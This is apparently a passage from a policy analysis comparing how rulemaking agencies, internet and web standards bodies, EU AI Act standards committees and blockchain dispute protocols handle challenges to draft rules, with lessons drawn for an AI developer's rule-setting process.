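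Few of the challengers were satisfied. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, predicted significant harm to the economy and complained that the board had seemingly ignored hundreds of pages of comments. Consumer Watchdog thought the rules were too weak. Any text that satisfied one of these groups would probably have made the other even more dissatisfied, so a gate requiring zero open challenges would most likely have left California with no rules on automated decisions.

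Even so, the businesses had won most of what they could have expected from a veto over the wider draft, and consumers got narrower protection than the agency first proposed. The agency wrote that it might revisit the definitions in later rulemakings. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that a Colorado law on automated decisions also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 and never put into effect.

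## Internet and web standards: objections judged by a third party

A US agency rules on challenges to its own drafts, and anyone who disagrees with the ruling has to go to court. Two technical standards organisations usually have someone who did not write the draft rule on challenges to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardises the protocols computers use to exchange data, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises much of what browsers do with web pages. Their standards are voluntary, so a standard that engineers decline to implement has little effect even after the organisation adopts it.

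### Rough consensus

The IETF drafts most standards in working groups, which anyone can join through a mailing list. The groups have no formal membership, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote, and they adopt drafts by "rough consensus" instead. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), explains that a group must address every challenge but need not accommodate it. The group's chair decides whether the group has addressed each challenge.

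1. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with the draft, rather than whether everyone likes it, and asks for reasons.
2. The group examines each reason. It may change the draft, or persuade the challenger that the point is a matter of taste.
3. If the challenger still disagrees, the chair judges whether the group has properly considered the consequences of making no change, and whether the draft still meets its technical requirements.
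4. If so, the chair declares rough consensus and explains to the challenger why the group will not accommodate the point.

The number of supporters does not by itself decide whether a group has consensus. Resnick imagines a hundred people supporting a protocol while five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another example, an engineer wants a group to use an algorithm that runs especially well on his company's hardware. After the other experts explain why the existing algorithm is safer, he recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to repeat his demand. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets none, the chair can still declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm. Resnick admits that this decision would be extremely hard to make and to defend on appeal.

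Under this approach, withdrawing a challenge does not close it. If challengers give up because they are tired, or drop a challenge in exchange for someone else dropping theirs, the group still has to answer the technical problem. This removes much of the incentive to hold out. The video company in the ibuprofen example could not trade its withdrawal for an advertisement, because withdrawing would not help the developer. The kidney patients' challenge would also stay open if the patients ran out of time or energy to pursue it.

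Resnick's document described how the IETF ought to work but changed none of its rules. He wrote it because groups were increasingly acting as if they were voting and letting majorities ignore minority concerns. For instance, chairs sometimes ask people in a room to hum for or against an option. This should only help them decide where to start the discussion, but some chairs had begun to treat the louder hum as the result.

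### A veto with a list of permitted grounds

A finished draft goes from the working group to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), about 15 area directors who each oversee a field such as security or routing. Any director can block a draft by entering a "Discuss" position, a challenge with a written explanation. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduces the IESG's guidance on when directors should use it. The table gives some of the grounds.

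| Enough to block a draft | Not enough |
|---|---|
| The protocol has a flaw that will stop it working properly | The director prefers another sound approach |
| Engineers would probably build versions that cannot work together | The wording is clumsy but does not affect what engineers would build |
| The draft would create serious security holes | An older protocol that the draft extends already has an unsolved problem |
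| The group left a substantive comment unanswered | The group has already dealt properly with the point |
| | The director suspects a defect and promises to explain it later |

The last entry describes the video company's challenge quite well. Under the guidance, directors should also not raise new points about unchanged text they have already reviewed, because someone who rereads a document for years may find a different problem each time. An AI developer could use this rule to keep amendments from reopening a whole draft to challenge.

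Under the procedure in IESG (2025), a director can normally keep a challenge open until satisfied. If only one director still objects, however, the others can override that director.

| Directors who oppose the draft | What can happen |
|---|---|
| One, with no support | The draft waits for a second meeting, which can approve it over the challenge |
| Two | The IESG's chair can call a special ballot, which two votes against cannot defeat |
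| Three or more | The special ballot fails, and the draft returns to the working group |

The first row assumes that the draft otherwise has enough support. The special ballot requires two thirds of the directors to vote yes and no more than two to vote no. If all 15 vote, at least 13 must be in favour, so the two-thirds requirement matters only when some directors do not vote. The IESG adopted the procedure for overriding a lone director in late 2008, according to the IETF (2009). A working group that gets its draft back may drop the topic or publish the text as an experiment rather than a standard.

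Challengers outside the IESG can appeal. Someone who disagrees with a working group's decision first takes the matter to the group's chair, then to the responsible area director, then to the whole IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. The Board can annul a decision but cannot decide in the IESG's place. An appeal must begin within two months of the decision becoming public, so a challenger cannot hold one back for years.

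### From a director to a council

At W3C, the counterpart of a blocking challenge is the formal objection. An individual can file one without belonging to a member organisation of the consortium. The objection must identify the disputed decision, summarise the issue and give reasons. It should also propose a change, even a vague one, that would remove the objection. W3C therefore asks at the outset what would satisfy the objector, which took days of bargaining to establish in the talks on autonomous weapons.

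For most of W3C's history its Director, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, had the final say on these challenges, often acting through the staff. As the consortium prepared to work without a Director, it needed a replacement that people would trust as much and that would focus on the good of the web as a whole, according to W3C's account of an early trial. Since 2023 a council has made the rulings. It combines two committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, with the staff.

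W3C staff first try to resolve a challenge, which W3C's guidance defines as finding a solution that nobody opposes. If they fail, they must begin forming a council within 90 days of the filing, and it should convene within another 45 days. The council decides whether to uphold or overrule the challenge, and can vote if it cannot reach consensus.

W3C says formal objections are rare when its ordinary discussions work well. But as with filibusters, a low count could also mean that drafters avoid proposals a powerful member would challenge.

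### The decentralised identifiers case

A decentralised identifier resembles a web address, but its user can create and control it without a central registry. W3C's standard defines a common format for these identifiers and the records they lead to. Separate specifications, called methods, define how to create and look up each type of identifier, and some methods use a blockchain.

W3C put the finished standard to its members on 3 August 2021, and Google, Apple and Mozilla filed challenges. They mainly objected that the standard included no methods, so two products could both comply with it and be unable to read each other's identifiers. They also feared that an open-ended list of methods would encourage incompatible systems. Mozilla added that some methods relied on central authorities after all, and that others used blockchains that consume large amounts of electricity.

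The Director overruled the challenges on 30 June 2022. He accepted that a common format was useful in itself and gave developers something to build on. He also said that the working group should produce standard methods in its next period of work, when members could examine how much energy each method used and how decentralised it was. W3C published the standard on 19 July 2022, 350 days after proposing it.

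Some supporters of the standard suspected the companies of protecting their own login services. The suspicion is plausible, but the standard did have the gap the companies complained about, and their complaint would pass any reasonable validity test. The Director could rule on the objections without deciding why the companies had raised them. If nobody but the challengers could have closed the challenges, the standard would probably have waited until at least one method was written and agreed on.

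The judge also caused delay. The arguments were on record by autumn 2021, but the ruling took most of another year. A judge shortens the time each challenge stays open only by ruling promptly, and the newer time limits cover the steps before a council convenes but not its deliberations. The ruling also could not force the challengers, Google, Apple and Mozilla, to support decentralised identifiers in their browsers.

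Postponing the methods let W3C publish what was ready, much as European bodies defer some challenges to standards for the AI Act. It also gave the challengers less leverage because the format they wanted to improve was already a standard.

### A standard for AI training preferences

The IETF is now using rough consensus to write a rule about AI companies' conduct. Website owners use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. Many owners also want to state whether AI developers may train models on their pages. Under the charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, a working group is to produce a vocabulary for such preferences, a way to attach them to content, and a standard method for reconciling multiple statements of preference. The charter excludes technical enforcement.

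The definitions could still matter a great deal. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that most of the largest American and European model developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to follow machine-readable preferences.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | The IETF charters the group, with documents on the vocabulary and on attaching preferences due by 31 August |
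| 18 September 2025 | The final comment period on a draft vocabulary ends, and the group fails to reach consensus |
| 23 September 2025 | The area director moves both deadlines to August 2026 |
| 14 September 2026 | Another version of the vocabulary appears, after the second deadline |
| 30 October 2026 | An Anthropic employee proposes a separate signal for AI training |
| 6 November 2026 | A chair polls the group about a possible meeting in February 2027 |

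The hardest disputes concern what happens after training, such as when a chatbot fetches a news article to answer a question and summarises it without ever training on it. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes arguments that summer over whether to include a broad category for such uses. In October the group discussed defining categories by a system's output rather than its input. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-written summary of a November meeting, describes the group as "back to square one".

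By March 2026 the chairs had removed many contentious terms from the draft. According to the IETF's minutes, the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) lists further discussions in April about search, whether to define categories by purpose or by technology, and how preferences relate to existing law. Cooper reports that by November the group had nearly settled its definition of training and had mostly agreed, provisionally, on search, but was still arguing about other uses.

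The public also has an interest in letting software read the web. Noble (2026) writes in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, for the digital rights organisation Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), that automated access supports important tools for finding, preserving and analysing information. A publisher's preference can therefore conflict with the interests of archivists and researchers as well as AI companies.

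These delays are weak evidence of obstruction. A chair can close a challenge once the group has answered it, but declaring it answered is much harder when large groups of participants want different results. Resnick acknowledges that deciding on the basis of challenges can be extremely difficult in those conditions. A third-party judge is a better remedy for one stubborn company than for a real disagreement about what a rule should do.

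The October proposal may make the group's decision less important. Website owners normally name a crawler in robots.txt and list the pages it should avoid. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, replaces the crawler's name with a word for a purpose, so one entry can tell every participating developer not to train on a page. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced support. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the company aims to implement the signal in the coming months while keeping its existing controls.

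Anyone can submit such a proposal, and this one has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper warns that it could become the standard in practice if website owners adopt it. The proposal uses the working group's definition of training but has no equivalent option for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market. Publishers would get a convenient signal sooner than the IETF could provide one, but the four companies would decide which preferences it covered, and no chair could require them to answer a challenge first.

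### Showing harm to a group's aims

Some workplaces judge whether a challenge is valid by the group's aims rather than by technical defects. In sociocracy, which the Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed at his family's electrical company, a group adopts a proposal when no member has a reasoned challenge to it. A challenger must explain how the proposal would interfere with the group's aims, and disliking it or preferring another option is not enough. Groups often adopt an imperfect proposal for a fixed period and then review it.

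Holacracy, a related system that Brian Robertson developed in the 2000s, has a more detailed test. Under its constitution, a challenge to a change in a team's roles or policies must meet roughly four conditions.

1. The proposal would make the team less able to fulfil its purpose or its responsibilities.
2. Adopting the proposal would cause the harm, which would not exist otherwise.
3. The harm is already foreseeable from known facts, or it might become serious before the team could correct it.
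4. The harm affects a role that the challenger holds in the team.

A developer could borrow the second and third conditions. The second requires a comparison with the status quo, which the six AI reviewers in the Santander experiment never had to make. The third resembles the weighing of harm against delay in the first section, because a mistake the team could easily correct later is a poor reason to wait.

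The fourth condition would suit AI rules poorly. It makes sense in a team whose members know their own jobs best, but the kidney patients hold no role at the developer, so their challenge would fail even if it were accurate. The first condition could also exclude them. If the developer defined its purpose as answering most users quickly, harm to a small group might not count. Whoever writes the statement of aims therefore has considerable power over which challenges are valid.

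The team elects a facilitator, who applies the Holacracy test. The facilitator may ask whether the challenger has given a reasoned argument for each condition, but may not reject the challenge because the argument seems factually wrong or unimportant. This restriction limits the facilitator's power to favour one side, but it also lets through false challenges that are well argued, and anyone with a language model can now write one.

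Holacracy partly makes up for this by requiring the challenger to help look for an amendment that removes the harm and still solves the proposer's problem. If the facilitator decides the challenger is not making an honest effort, the challenge lapses. The video company, which could not name the study it wanted, would probably lose its challenge at this stage.

### Who appoints the judge

If a judge can overrule the video company, the company loses its veto. It would then have reason to seek influence over the judge or whoever appoints the judge.

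| Body | Who can close a challenge | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| IETF working group | The chair | The area director |
| IESG | The challenging director, or colleagues by override | A nominating committee |
| W3C | The council | Mainly the member organisations, which elect most of the two committees |
| Holacracy team | The challenger, or the facilitator if the challenge is invalid or the challenger will not cooperate | The team |

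A dispute over copy-protected video shows how hard it can be for a judge to look impartial. W3C proposed a standard way for browsers to play such video, and the EFF wanted members to promise not to sue people who bypassed the protection for lawful purposes, such as testing its security. In July 2017 W3C's Director overruled or set aside all the challenges. Cory Doctorow, who was running the EFF's appeal, noted in Boing Boing's *EFF has appealed the W3C's decision to make DRM for the web* (2017) that nobody had ever used the appeals process successfully. An appeal needed support from 5% of members to trigger a vote of all members.

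The EFF lost the appeal vote in September by 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions, and then resigned from W3C. Berners-Lee's ruling had a reasonable basis. He had argued that companies would use copy protection with or without a standard, and major browsers already supported it. But W3C depends on its members' fees, and some of the largest members had built the technology. Critics could suspect that this had influenced the ruling, and he could not prove otherwise. The appeal did not settle the suspicion, because the voters were the same organisations that paid the fees.

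To make its appointments harder to capture, the IETF draws the ten voting members of its nominating committee at random from volunteers who have taken part in recent meetings. It also allows no more than two voting members from the same employer, so no single company can win a majority. Without this limit, a company whose employees made up 30% of a large pool of volunteers would get at least six of the ten seats about 5% of the time. However, a company's suppliers and allies count separately, and a large company can more easily pay for its staff to attend meetings.

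The judges can also gain power by writing the test that decides which objections are valid. The IESG publishes the criteria for its members' blocking challenges, and Nottingham's draft proposed giving the wider IETF community control over those criteria. An AI developer could let its referee apply the test but not change it.

Appeals help most when the people who hear them are independent of the first judge. Suppose a narrow interest has a 10% chance of controlling each of the four levels in the IETF's process, from the chair to the Internet Architecture Board. If the levels are independent, it has a 0.01% chance of controlling all four. If whoever controls one level always controls the rest, the chance stays at 10%. The IETF falls in between, because the area director who appoints a chair hears the first appeal against that chair and also sits on the IESG, which hears the next.

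An AI company that appointed its referee and heard the appeals itself would be close to the second case. It could instead let patients' groups, researchers and businesses nominate candidates, then choose one by lot for each disputed rule. The video company might still occasionally get a sympathetic referee, but it would not know in advance which draft that referee would judge.

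## European standards for the AI Act: objections deferred to the next version

At the IETF or W3C, somebody has to rule on a serious challenge before a standard can go ahead. In October 2025, the bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act allowed themselves to publish a draft that enough countries vote for, even if challenges to it are still open, and to deal with those challenges in the next version.

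The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. It requires these systems to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, but does not specify how accurate they must be or what a human overseer must be able to do.

### Why the law leaves the detail to a committee

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. Recognised European bodies write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular law. If the Commission approves a finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. According to the Commission,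 this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. Some of these come close to AI behavioural rules. For example, a standard on human oversight could specify when a system must stop and let a person decide. Others regulate how a company organises its work.

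CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, accepted the request. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. A standard normally goes through five stages.

1. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft in a working group, by consensus.
2. The draft goes out to public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote on the draft. Two JTC 21 enquiries that opened in autumn 2025 ran for about 12 weeks each.
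3. The working group goes through the comments and decides what to change. A critical comment is a challenge, and the group closes it at this stage.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard, and the Commission reviews it.

Under the definition that international and European standards bodies share, consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance, and that the group has tried to reconcile conflicting arguments. This does not require unanimity, so a lone expert has no veto, though a whole industry might. The votes need a qualified majority, so no single country has a veto either.

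### Three years to the first standard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| April and August 2025 | The original deadline and a later one pass |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the exceptional measures |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry on the first draft standard, on quality management, closes |
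| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt that standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

CEN and CENELEC had warned that they would be late. Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported that the two bodies expected the work to extend into 2026, so that the standards would reflect the state of the art and have the consensus of European stakeholders.

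The last two dates in the table come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. EN 18286 describes how companies should set up a quality management system, the procedures and records they use to control how they develop and maintain an AI system. In September 2026, Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed 18 JTC 21 documents as published and 35 as in development. Of the major published documents, only EN 18286 set requirements for complying with the Act. The risk management standard and the first part of a trustworthiness framework, which covers human oversight, were still drafts.

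CEN and CENELEC wanted the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Any draft that had not begun its enquiry by late September had almost no chance of meeting that date, even if it skipped the formal vote.

### Publish now, answer later

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two measures in October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups "for information and final comments". They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version and start preparing it immediately after publication.

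MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported on 23 October that several of the key people involved opposed the move. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would still see each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that JTC 21's chair had drawn up an implementation plan to take the experts' concerns into account.

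The reply addresses the first measure better than the second. Someone who dislikes a small group's text can still challenge it in the enquiry, but may not get an answer until the standard is already in use.

The deferral follows from the voting rules. CEN's ordinary procedure already lets a committee skip the formal vote in some cases, but CEN must then publish the enquiry draft with only editorial corrections, because a technical change would produce a text that no country had voted on. Even sound objections therefore have to wait for the next version if they call for technical changes. Under the ordinary procedure, however, the committee still submits a table of its decisions on the comments.

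A national body that liked most of a draft could once vote for it in the enquiry and rely on the working group to fix the rest before the formal vote. When the formal vote might be skipped, a national body with a serious challenge must either accept the flaw for now or vote against the whole draft. It can stop publication only if enough others also vote no.

An AI developer could do the same with the ibuprofen rule by publishing the draft immediately and deferring all three challenges to the next version. The video company could no longer delay the rule, which is what the developer wants. But the rule would also go into use without the questions about age and kidney disease.

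### When is it better to adopt first?

The answer depends largely on how soon the next version arrives. As in the first section's calculation, b is the daily benefit of a sound rule and p the chance of a serious defect. Let h be the daily harm that such a defect would do. Suppose the developer could resolve the challenges in T days if it did so before adoption, and would take k times as long afterwards. Adopting first is then better if

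(1 − p)b > p[kh + (k − 1)b].

The left side is the benefit of having a sound rule early. The right side is the harm a defective rule does until the next version, plus the benefit users lose because the corrected rule comes later than it could have. Both sides are averages per day of the original wait, so T cancels out.

Suppose p is one in five and a defect does twice as much harm each day as a sound rule does good. Adopting first is then better unless correcting the rule after adoption takes over about two thirds longer than correcting it before, in which case waiting is better. The formula assumes that a correction ends the harm, so it is not a reason to adopt a doubtful rule about weapons first and repair it later.

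Corrections may well take longer after adoption. Publishing a standard makes it the status quo, so people who like its text gain from delay. Companies that have built their procedures around the first version are reluctant to pay for new ones, and following that version still protects them as long as the Commission's citation stands. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version immediately but set no date for finishing it. A developer that defers challenges could commit to resolving them by a set date, and let the contested part of a rule lapse if it misses that date.

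European law also lets a member state or the European Parliament file a formal objection, after publication, to a cited standard that falls short of the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Consumer groups and companies cannot file an objection themselves.

The deferral may not have been used yet. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) celebrates the first standard but does not mention whether its formal vote took place. Nearly six months passed between the end of the enquiry and adoption, which was long enough for the working group to resolve comments and hold a second vote as usual. The standard's success is therefore poor evidence for or against adopting a standard before resolving objections.

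CEN also plans a milder version for standards in general. From early 2027, under its *Improving the EN Development Process*, a committee will be able to publish directly after a positive enquiry only if it has considered all the comments and agreed to make no technical changes. If it makes a technical change, the draft must go to a formal vote. Unlike the exceptional measure for AI, this keeps the duty to consider each challenge before adoption, and it still saves time on drafts that need no correction.

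### Was anyone obstructing?

The subject was difficult, and JTC 21's instructions changed while it worked. The Commission made its first request about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one based on the final text. An existing international standard on managing AI might have saved some work, but the Commission found that its concept of risk and its aims differed from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard on quality management. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each covered. These are mostly problems of drafting and coordination, which would have taken time to fix even if every expert had agreed about policy.

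The committee also seems to have taken on too much. On 30 September 2025 the boards postponed new proposals unconnected with the Commission's request, and a year later the committee had 35 documents in development. One of its finished standards sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists, which is not among the ten areas the Commission asked for. Experts may have spent time on such projects that they could have spent on risk management, although people who volunteer for one subject are not always useful on another.

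The role of consensus is harder to judge. The working group for quality and risk management agreed unanimously on its quality management draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. Consensus was therefore possible, but it took almost two and a half years from the first request, on what may have been one of the less contentious subjects. The same group was still working through requests to reconsider parts of its risk management draft. Reopening settled text can keep a group busy for a long time without anyone intending delay. Honest reviewers who file challenges at random can have the same effect on a gate that requires zero open challenges.

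In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Their request is not evidence that they delayed the standards, and neither the newsletter nor the Commission's account of the delay describes deliberate obstruction in JTC 21.

That absence would be more reassuring if outsiders could see the committee at work. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to participating organisations, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent. If one company's employees had repeatedly reopened the same clause, the public record probably would not show it. On the available evidence, the best explanation for the delay is that an overstretched committee was given a hard task, with the need for consensus adding an unknown amount of time.

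### The law waits for the standards

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not legally depend on standards, but without a standard to follow, companies would have had to guess what compliance required. The next issue of the ETUC newsletter reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties and tying their start to the availability of standards and other support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, then set fixed dates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the original duties would have begun.

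| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Job applicants will therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections. The delay in JTC 21 is more serious than the delay of an ordinary voluntary standard because it largely harms people who were not on the committee.

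Fixed dates give opponents of the law less reason to slow the committee down. If the duties began only once the standards were ready, each extra month of drafting could postpone them by a month, up to whatever final date the EU set. With fixed dates, a company that delays a standard also delays its own easiest way to comply. It can still hope the EU will postpone the duties again, and the first postponement makes that hope more reasonable. For the same reason, a developer should avoid making a whole safety policy wait for the last rule needed to apply it.

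If the standards committees fail, the Act lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, which also give companies a presumption of conformity. A credible threat to do so might discourage holdouts, since they would lose their say in the text. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use the power at that stage and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It preferred to issue guidance in the meantime.

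### A code that no participant could block

The same law produced another set of rules much faster. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers of models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots, can meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright and, for the most capable models, on safety and security. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who rewrote the text after each round of comments.

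| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Drafting opens with almost 1,000 participants |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the code passes |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties that the code covers begin to apply |

The chairs finished in a little over nine months, ten weeks late, whereas EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's request. The chairs could close any challenge by changing the text or leaving it unchanged, so nobody had to withdraw a challenge and no participant could veto a draft.

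The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards. They must set requirements that a company in any industry can test itself against, whereas the code addresses a much smaller group of developers and can leave them more discretion. The code also has a weaker legal effect. The Commission endorsed it as a way to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Even so, much of the difference must come from letting a few people decide when the discussion was over.

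Companies could still refuse to sign. Meta did so in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision stopped OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others from signing the whole code. But a code without the leading developers would have achieved little, so the chairs had to care more about those companies' acceptance of the text than about a consumer group's. A large developer could therefore win concessions by threatening not to sign, much as it could with a veto, though the threat would be weaker because the company would still have to obey the law.

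In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. Civil society groups also objected when the third draft made it optional for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Organisations of authors and other rights holders said the final copyright chapter failed to protect their work.

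The chairs had a proper reason to meet with developers, since they needed to know how companies test their models. But when chairs have no duty to answer each challenge, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they rejected an argument or overlooked it. A US agency that narrows a rule has to explain why in writing, and a court may check the explanation. An AI developer that copied the code's procedure could keep it fast and still publish a short reason for rejecting each serious challenge.

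### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory has made similar complaints about JTC 21. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), it counted 143 members and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. According to the European Commission, the committee's own survey in March 2025 showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

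Both counts could be roughly right, because they may cover different people or classify them differently. A self-employed consultant might count as independent in the survey and as a business interest in the campaigners' list. A head count also doesn't measure influence. An expert whose employer pays for years of meetings can shape a text more than several who attend occasionally, and a small drafting group of "already-active experts" will tend to favour people with such support.

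The committee has some protection against capture. Four EU-funded organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions follow its work. The small-business organisation leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC helped to write that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But only the national bodies vote on the finished standards.

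Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to require public minutes, disclosure of experts' employers and rules on conflicts of interest. It took its case to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission answered that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise. This is a fair reason not to bar such experts, but a weak reason to keep their employers undisclosed. The Commission could not see the experts' employers, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

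Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her announcement two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

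The Ombudsman cleared the Commission's supervision, which was the subject of the inquiry. This does not show that the committee is free of capture, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit. Secrecy is also a bigger problem when a standards body defers challenges, because outsiders who cannot see which challenges were open at publication cannot check whether the next version answers them. A developer that adopts a rule before resolving challenges to it should therefore publish the open challenges alongside the rule, with the challengers' interests and the date by which it will reply.

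## Blockchain dispute systems: deposits and a fixed deadline

Some blockchain systems keep the strict gate but limit the delay, whereas the European standards bodies allowed challenges to be deferred. These systems accept a claim after a fixed period unless someone challenges it and puts down a deposit, which the loser forfeits. Their designers expect some challengers to obstruct, so they calculate how much delay an attacker could buy.

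### How the gate works

Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions for users of Ethereum, a larger and more expensive blockchain. About once an hour, a participant posts a claim on Ethereum about the results, such as who owns what after the latest transactions. Ethereum does not repeat the computation. It accepts the claim if nobody posts a rival one within about a week, called the challenge period. Users who want to move money back to Ethereum have to wait until the claim is accepted.

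Anyone can challenge an Arbitrum claim by posting a different result with a deposit. Ethereum cannot accept either claim while both stand, so a claim passes only when no challenge is open. When a session of the Polish parliament ran out of time, its laws were lost, but an Arbitrum claim succeeds if time runs out with no challenge. A false claim can therefore succeed if nobody checks it. According to Arbitrum's documentation, people with no incentive to check claims tend to rely on others to do so.

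Ethereum closes a challenge by finding the step where the two sides disagree. Suppose they report different results for a computation of a million steps. They first compare their results at the halfway point. If these match, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They then halve the disputed part again in the same way. After about 20 halvings only one step is left, and Ethereum runs that step itself to see who is right.

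Each side has a clock that runs only on its own turn, as in chess, and loses if its clock runs out. The clocks have to allow extra time because an attacker might temporarily keep the defenders' messages off Ethereum. The *Stage 1 update* from L2BEAT, a group that monitors such networks, explains that Ethereum's users would need about six days to detect and defeat the worst attack of this kind, which leaves one day of a seven-day period for the dispute. Arbitrum's period is only six days and eight hours because it was set on the assumption that Ethereum adds a block every 13 seconds instead of every 12.

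### Buying delay one deposit at a time

Ed Felten of Offchain Labs, the company that built Arbitrum, describes two earlier versions in *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*. In the 2018 design, an attacker could post a false claim, lose the dispute and a deposit, and then post another false claim. Each defeat sent the network back to where it had started, so an attacker with enough money could stop progress forever.

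From 2020, Arbitrum allowed rival claims to exist at the same time and eliminated their backers through one-on-one disputes. Nobody could take part in more than one dispute at a time. An attacker with ten deposits could exploit this rule.

1. The attacker puts one deposit behind a false claim and nine behind the true one, using ten different identities.
2. The false claim's backer enters a dispute with one of the nine accomplices before any honest participant can.
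3. The accomplice uses up as much time as possible and then loses on purpose.
4. The backer moves on to the next accomplice, and faces an honest participant only after all nine have lost.

Felten estimates that N deposits can cause about N challenge periods of delay. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, estimate about 2N, because the two sides of a sham dispute can each use up a full clock. Arbitrum dealt with the threat by restricting standing to an approved list of somewhat more than ten well-known parties.

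An AI developer that heard challengers one at a time would have the same weakness. In the ibuprofen example, the video company could recruit nine allies to file challenges they expected to lose, and the kidney patients would have to wait behind them.

### Handling every challenge at once

Arbitrum One replaced this protocol with BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay, on 12 February 2025. Under BoLD, a claim must include a digital fingerprint of every intermediate result as well as the final one. A false halfway result doesn't match the fingerprint, which immediately exposes the participant who gave it. An accomplice therefore can't back the true claim and then lose on purpose, and any honest participant can take over the defence of that claim from another.

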